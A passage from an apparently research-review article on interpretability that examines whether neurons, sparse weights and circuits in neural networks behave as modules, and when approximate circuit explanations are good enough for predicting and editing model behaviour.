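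The neurons showed the reverse. Removing a task's neurons damaged that task far more than removing another task's neurons, but a median of only 4% of the neurons used for one example were also used for at least half of the other examples. Units between the two sizes might work better. Li and Subramani found preliminary evidence that sparse dictionary features don't solve the problem either.

Sparse weights can also look modular without making the computation more modular. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier and retrained the rest. The remaining weights split more cleanly into groups. Zhang's score for this, which compares the weights with randomly shuffled ones, rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and to 1.03 at 90%.

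However, pruning did not shrink the circuits for recognising individual classes. When Zhang compared equally faithful circuits, they used about 15% of the nodes in the dense model and slightly more in the pruned models. Circuits for different classes also shared at least as many nodes after pruning as before. The pruned circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because the whole model had far fewer.

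Zhang prevented the normalisation effect by keeping each divisor at or above its value in the full model. That may be one reason the result differs from Drori's, where sparse models usually had fewer nodes in their circuits. Another may be that Drori's models were sparse during their original training and could learn computations suited to sparsity, while Zhang's had already learned a dense solution.

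There is some evidence that single weights have stable roles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights have a robust description, a higher share than among all non-zero weights.

Evidence on recombination is scarcer. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu used proofs that need either one logical rule or a combination of rules. They identified the components that appeared in the circuit for a combination but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Removing these components from a sparse model lowered its accuracy on combinations but left its accuracy on single rules largely unchanged. This is consistent with the model reusing its single-rule components and adding others to connect them. A more direct test would combine two components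 that the model had never used together.

### When an approximation is enough

Few parts of a large network are likely to pass all three tests perfectly, but people can still treat a part as a module if its interactions with other parts are weak. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured such interactions directly by choosing 12 neurons for each question and testing all 4,096 subsets of them in three small language models. To answer one question correctly with "Scar", the model must first work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. When Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the activations they have when the model is asked only who the main character is, the model answered "Simba".

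The neurons' effects were nearly additive. A scaled sum of their separate effects explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs showed a clear interaction. On average, a subset had about 80% of the effect that a simple sum would predict. This is close enough for a quick estimate of what a few neurons do together.

The same experiments also show limits to treating these groups as separate modules. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no shared neurons could each change it alone. The groups also had much weaker effects on other questions. In a separate test on capital cities, 12 neurons passed nearly every check. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, their effects added up almost perfectly, and the result carried over to new questions. But replacing their values with those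 from other questions changed almost nothing, because those values barely varied between questions. The neurons supplied something the model needs for all such questions and showed no sign of holding information about any particular city.

Bushnaq and colleagues defend approximation on practical grounds. Components that seem inactive still take part in the computation, but they may matter only when unusual combinations of components are removed, which nobody would do in practice. An explanation that leaves them out is much shorter and still predicts nearly everything of interest. Méloux and colleagues note that competing explanations are less of a problem if the aim is to predict or control behaviour, since more than one can serve that purpose.

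Approximate modules are therefore useful when someone can check the result. A researcher can use a circuit to predict which inputs a model will fail on, then run the model to check. A hidden unit can guide the design of a protein that a laboratory then tests. An engineer can edit one component and measure what else changes. Zhang's circuits were useful in this way even though they overlapped. After pruning damaged the classifier, restoring the deleted weights in a class's own circuit undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere.

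An approximation is not enough to show that a model has lost an ability, because removing one part may leave another that does the same job, as when the output is the larger of two features. Combining hundreds of local explanations is also risky, since small interactions can add up. So is relying on an explanation when someone is choosing inputs to defeat it. Li and Subramani's results suggest that disabling whole attention heads and MLP blocks to remove one ability may harm unrelated abilities about as much as the intended one.
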